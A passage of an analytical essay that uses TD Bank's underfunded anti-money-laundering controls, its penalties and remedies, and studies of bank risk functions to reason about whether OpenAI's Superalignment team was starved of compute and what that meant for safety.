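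A third effect was on reports of suspicious customers. Branch staff could send these to a central team, which was regularly understaffed, partly because of the flat budget. In August 2020 a manager let the team tell branches that they needn't send more reports about certain customers unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. One of those customers was a money-laundering network run by Da Ying Sze, who brought in large amounts of cash and gave branch employees gift cards. Several employees took the instruction to mean that the bank accepted the risk.

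Sze's network moved about $474 million through TD, and three networks together moved more than $670 million. Sze told investigators that TD had by far the most permissive procedures of the banks he tried. This is the case's most direct link between the budget and harm, but it doesn't show how much laundering a better-funded program would have stopped, since Sze's bribes and the branches' failure to record his name on official reports also helped him. Five other employees opened accounts for money launderers who withdrew cash in Colombia.

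### The people who kept the budget down

The people who run an underfunded control function may support the limits on its budget. TD's senior executives set the rule on flat budgets, but the two people in charge of money-laundering controls applied it willingly, and both praised themselves for it in their annual self-assessments. They wrote that they had developed the program within the flat budget "without compromising risk appetite", meaning that the bank was taking no more risk than it had agreed to.

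The anti-money-laundering officer for the American bank needed approval from the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer for her annual budget and for every hire. She did not control the monitoring technology, because the head of that technology reported to the chief.

In 2016, as head of the unit that investigated alerts, she told senior managers that it was short of more than a dozen full-time employees, but recommended waiting before hiring any. In 2019 a senior executive questioned whether the program had adequate resources. The chief responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". Managers were slow to pass requests for more resources up to the directors. The directors of the American holding company heard that inadequate staffing was a cause of the problems, but they also heard optimistic forecasts and didn't act in time.

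This weakens one design that might protect a safety budget, a yearly log of refused requests. At TD, the log would have shown fairly few refusals, because the people who should have made some of the requests never did. Professional standards for internal auditors require the head of the team to tell the board about a shortage, but at TD that would also have depended on an officer who counted low spending as an achievement. Either rule works better if the head's pay and appraisal don't reward her for saving money. OpenAI's case differs, since insiders describe a team that kept asking for chips and a leader who complained when he didn't get them.

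Earlier penalties had little effect on TD's budget. In 2013 it paid $37.5 million after missing a fraud run by a Florida lawyer, and FinCEN's director criticised the use of "a poorly resourced and trained staff" for such critical work. In February 2018 another American bank settled a case that was partly about its failure to test whether its scenarios were missing suspicious activity. TD's American officer assured an internal committee that TD ran such tests. By then TD had effectively stopped them, citing limited resources. Over the next five years it tested one of its roughly 40 American scenarios.

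### Penalties and remedies

TD agreed to pay the Justice Department a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit another $452 million. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion but credited $543 million of payments to other agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed $450 million, and the Federal Reserve imposed $123.5 million. After the agencies' credits, the penalties totaled roughly $3 billion. TD's American bank had net income of about $2.3 billion in 2023. Years of flat budgets probably saved TD a good deal less than the penalties, though nobody has published an estimate.

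The remedies address resources more directly than the penalties do. Under the plea, TD must routinely determine what resources its compliance program needs and check whether it has "in fact" committed them. An independent monitor oversees the repairs for FinCEN, for a term of four years according to the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. The monitor also reviews whether the officer in charge of the program has the authority to incur costs. FinCEN also imposed its first accountability review, which examines individual employees' roles and whether they failed to raise problems.

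The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) ties compliance spending to growth, which executives and shareholders want. TD's American banks cannot grow beyond their total assets on 30 September 2024 until they have fixed their compliance problems. If they miss the deadline, the OCC can make them cut their assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year they are late. With total assets of $367 billion, the first cut could reach almost $26 billion.

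At least 30 days before the bank pays a dividend or buys back shares, the directors must also certify in writing that it has put appropriate resources and staff into the repairs, and describe how it is allocating its compliance resources. The directors are judging their own company, and "appropriate" is as vague here as in the rules on adequate resources. But the regulator receives the certificate before the money leaves the bank, and a director who signs a false one takes a personal risk.

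TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, after regulators had begun to investigate, so it could have hired earlier and chose not to. Late hiring has its own problems. In American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles*, consultants said that banks under enforcement orders often add too few people, and that reviews of their needs sometimes consider the bank's size but overlook its future products. TD had already used contractors to work through its alerts, but its own staff complained that the contractors' work was "shoddy" and created more confusion. The bank began using its new monitoring software only in August 2024, more than three years after choosing it.

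HSBC's American bank went through something similar a decade earlier. It "severely understaffed" its anti-money-laundering controls from 2006 to 2010, according to the Department of Justice. In January 2010 it had 92 full-time employees and 25 consultants doing this work. By May 2012 it had about 880 employees and 267 consultants. It spent $244 million on the work in 2011, roughly nine times as much as in 2009. In 2012 the bank forfeited more than $1.25 billion, paid $665 million in civil penalties and accepted a monitor for five years, as Breuer announced in *Assistant Attorney General Lanny Breuer Speaks at HSBC Press Conference*.

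HSBC also took back deferred bonuses from some of its most senior American compliance and anti-money-laundering officers. A similar penalty would have given TD's two officers a reason to put their doubts about the budget in writing.

### What compelled records add

The TD records answer much of the Justice Department's question about refused requests for resources. The public accounts of OpenAI barely begin to.

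| What an outsider would want to know | TD Bank | OpenAI's Superalignment team |
|---|---|---|
| Resources over time | Spending was lower in 2021 than in 2018, while profits grew | One estimate, 1–2% of compute, for the whole ten months |
| Who held them down | Senior executives set the rule, and two officers applied it | Executives refused requests, according to anonymous sources |
| Reasons | Emails and planning notes from the time, citing cost and lack of capacity | One reported remark, that the pledge had never been realistic |
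| Work left undone | Particular projects, with the dates when managers postponed them | The team's "more ambitious ideas", which no source has described |
| Company's position | Admitted the facts in its plea | Has published no figures |

The two officers' self-assessments are perhaps the best example. A reporter who interviewed former TD employees might have heard that the bank was stingy, but would have been much less likely to hear that the heads of the program had listed a flat budget among their accomplishments, because neither had reason to mention it.

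The TD records are not neutral, however, because prosecutors wrote the statement of facts to support a conviction and chose the emails that showed fault. The bank's lawyers agreed to the text, but the individuals it describes did not have to. A request that the bank refused for a good reason would be of little use to a prosecutor and might not appear in the statement.

The bigger problem is that investigators look closely at banks where something has gone wrong. If 100 banks held their compliance budgets flat, another 100 let them grow, and five in each group laundered money, investigators who examined the ten failures would find flat budgets at half of them. They might well blame the budgets, although a flat budget had made no difference. Finding out whether flat budgets matter requires also looking at the 190 banks that didn't fail.

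### Studies of many banks

In *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Between 1995 and 2010, companies with a higher index one year had lower tail risk (exposure to very large losses) the next. They also had a higher return on assets. Companies with a high index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better stock returns during it.

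A cautious company might hire strong risk managers and also make safer loans, even if the risk managers had no effect on the lending. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this in an earlier, 2010 version of the study, which covered the 74 largest listed companies. They compared each company with itself from 2000 to 2008, which removes any permanent difference in caution between companies, and allowed for size, profitability and the chief executive's pay incentives. Stronger risk management was still linked to lower risk, even after a further test for the possibility that changes in risk lead companies to change their controls. A new chief executive who becomes more careful about everything at once could still produce the same pattern.

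A second limit of the index is that it covers how each company organised its risk function but not how much the company spent on it. A company could have an influential chief risk officer with too few staff. The Justice Department said TD's program "appeared adequate on paper", with a qualified officer, written policies and regular reports to directors.

Two other studies come closer to measuring resources, though the resources are those of government supervisors. A 2021 study by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche examined the effects of an office move. In 1983 the federal regulator of thrifts, institutions that mostly took savings and lent for housing, moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Many of the supervisors stayed behind, and for a while the region's thrifts faced much less scrutiny. They took more risks than thrifts elsewhere.

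This design is strong because the regulator didn't move the office in response to reckless lending there. It is weaker because the region included Texas, where an oil-linked property boom at the time gave lenders a reason to gamble regardless of supervision. Comparing thrifts with similar ones elsewhere controls for national changes, such as new laws that gave thrifts more freedom, but it can't fully control for a local boom.

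In a 2020 study, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used data on how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time. Supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so the largest bank in one district gets more of their hours than a bank of the same size and kind that ranks tenth in another. The researchers matched banks in this way and found that those with more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, with no loss of growth or profitability. Being the most prominent bank in an area may also make managers more careful for reasons unrelated to supervision, which matching on size and risk would not catch.

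These two studies apply more to the government offices that will enforce AI laws than to a team inside a company, because a government supervisor has legal powers and a budget that the company can't control. None of the three studies measures what a company spent on its own control function, which is the quantity in dispute at OpenAI.

### Whether more compute buys more safety

Whether extra compute makes a difference to safety depends on the kind of safety work. If it made none, a shortage at OpenAI would matter only as a broken promise.

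The effect of underfunding can be calculated for some kinds of testing. If a model does something dangerous in one of every million ordinary conversations, and the developer runs *n* test conversations at random, the chance of seeing the problem at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is one in a million. That chance is about 26% with 300,000 tests, 63% with a million, and 95% with three million. A team that got a tenth of the compute it needed for three million tests would probably miss the problem, while tripling the compute it needed would add less than five percentage points to the chance of finding it.

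Software that searches for weak points can find them with far fewer attempts than random testing. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and detect dangerous behavior when it occurs. TD's Zelle scenarios show how the second assumption can fail. The bank could have run them on ten times as many payments and still found almost nothing, because it had set the thresholds in the wrong place.

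Research has no comparable formula. The Superalignment team's paper on weak-to-strong generalization doesn't show what the team would have found with ten times as many chips. The more ambitious ideas that the compute shortage reportedly held back might have failed. In Gan's model, the link between safety compute and safety knowledge is an assumption.

TD's backlogs suggest that extra compute might be wasted if the next stage of oversight is understaffed. When the bank finally assigned more analysts to its alerts, they found more suspicious customers, and requests to close accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019. But until about that summer, one person was reviewing the requests to close personal accounts, so the backlog moved from alerts to account closures.

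An AI developer could do the same with chips. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher and run many copies of it. Suppose 100 copies each produce one result a day, and 25 human researchers can each check two a day. The researchers can check half of the results. If the company doubles the number of copies, they can check only a quarter. The extra chips would help only if the company also hired people who can judge the work or found a reliable way for models to judge it. The Superalignment team was formed partly to find such a way.

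A shortage can be just as wasteful. According to FinCEN, TD rejected a request for more computer memory during a software upgrade because of the cost. The bank expected to finish the upgrade by October 2017 but took until December 2019, after staffing, funding and technical problems. It also stopped changing its scenarios for most of that time. A small saving on one part of a system can delay everyone who depends on it, and an alignment team can be similarly delayed while it waits for a large enough block of chips.

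### Where the evidence conflicts

In the studies, banks with stronger risk functions or more attentive supervisors took fewer risks, and TD's records show some of the steps by which a weak risk function allows harm. These findings are broadly consistent, but the case files and the studies differ on what oversight costs.

Ellul and Yerramilli found higher returns at companies with strong risk functions, and a study of supervisors' hours found no loss of profit. TD's executives treated compliance spending as a direct cut to earnings, and for most of a decade they were right. The difference arises because the studies mainly measure losses that a bank bears itself, such as bad loans. A bank that funds a good risk department may get the money back in the next recession. Money laundering mostly hurts other people, and TD paid for it only when prosecutors forced it to. Alignment research is closer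 to money-laundering controls, since much of the danger OpenAI described would fall on people outside the company. The finding that strong controls pay for themselves is therefore a poor guide to what an AI developer will do if left alone.

The evidence on outside supervision also conflicts. More supervision reduced risk on average, but the gaps at TD lasted for years even though the OCC examined the bank regularly. In 2018 the OCC linked delays in TD's technology projects to nearly all of the bank's outstanding problems with money-laundering controls. TD told examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing stronger monitoring of high-risk customers, but its chief anti-money-laundering officer had already put the project on hold, partly because of its cost. Examiners can judge much of a bank's lending from its loan book, but unless they can see the budget, they depend much more on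 managers to tell them whether a company is funding a project.

OpenAI is an awkward case for the study of risk functions. Five of Kahn's sources thought Sutskever's standing had protected the team until he lost it, which fits the idea that a powerful head makes a difference. But the source who said the team was short of compute from the start described a situation closer to TD's, where people with senior titles and access to the directors ran an underfunded program.
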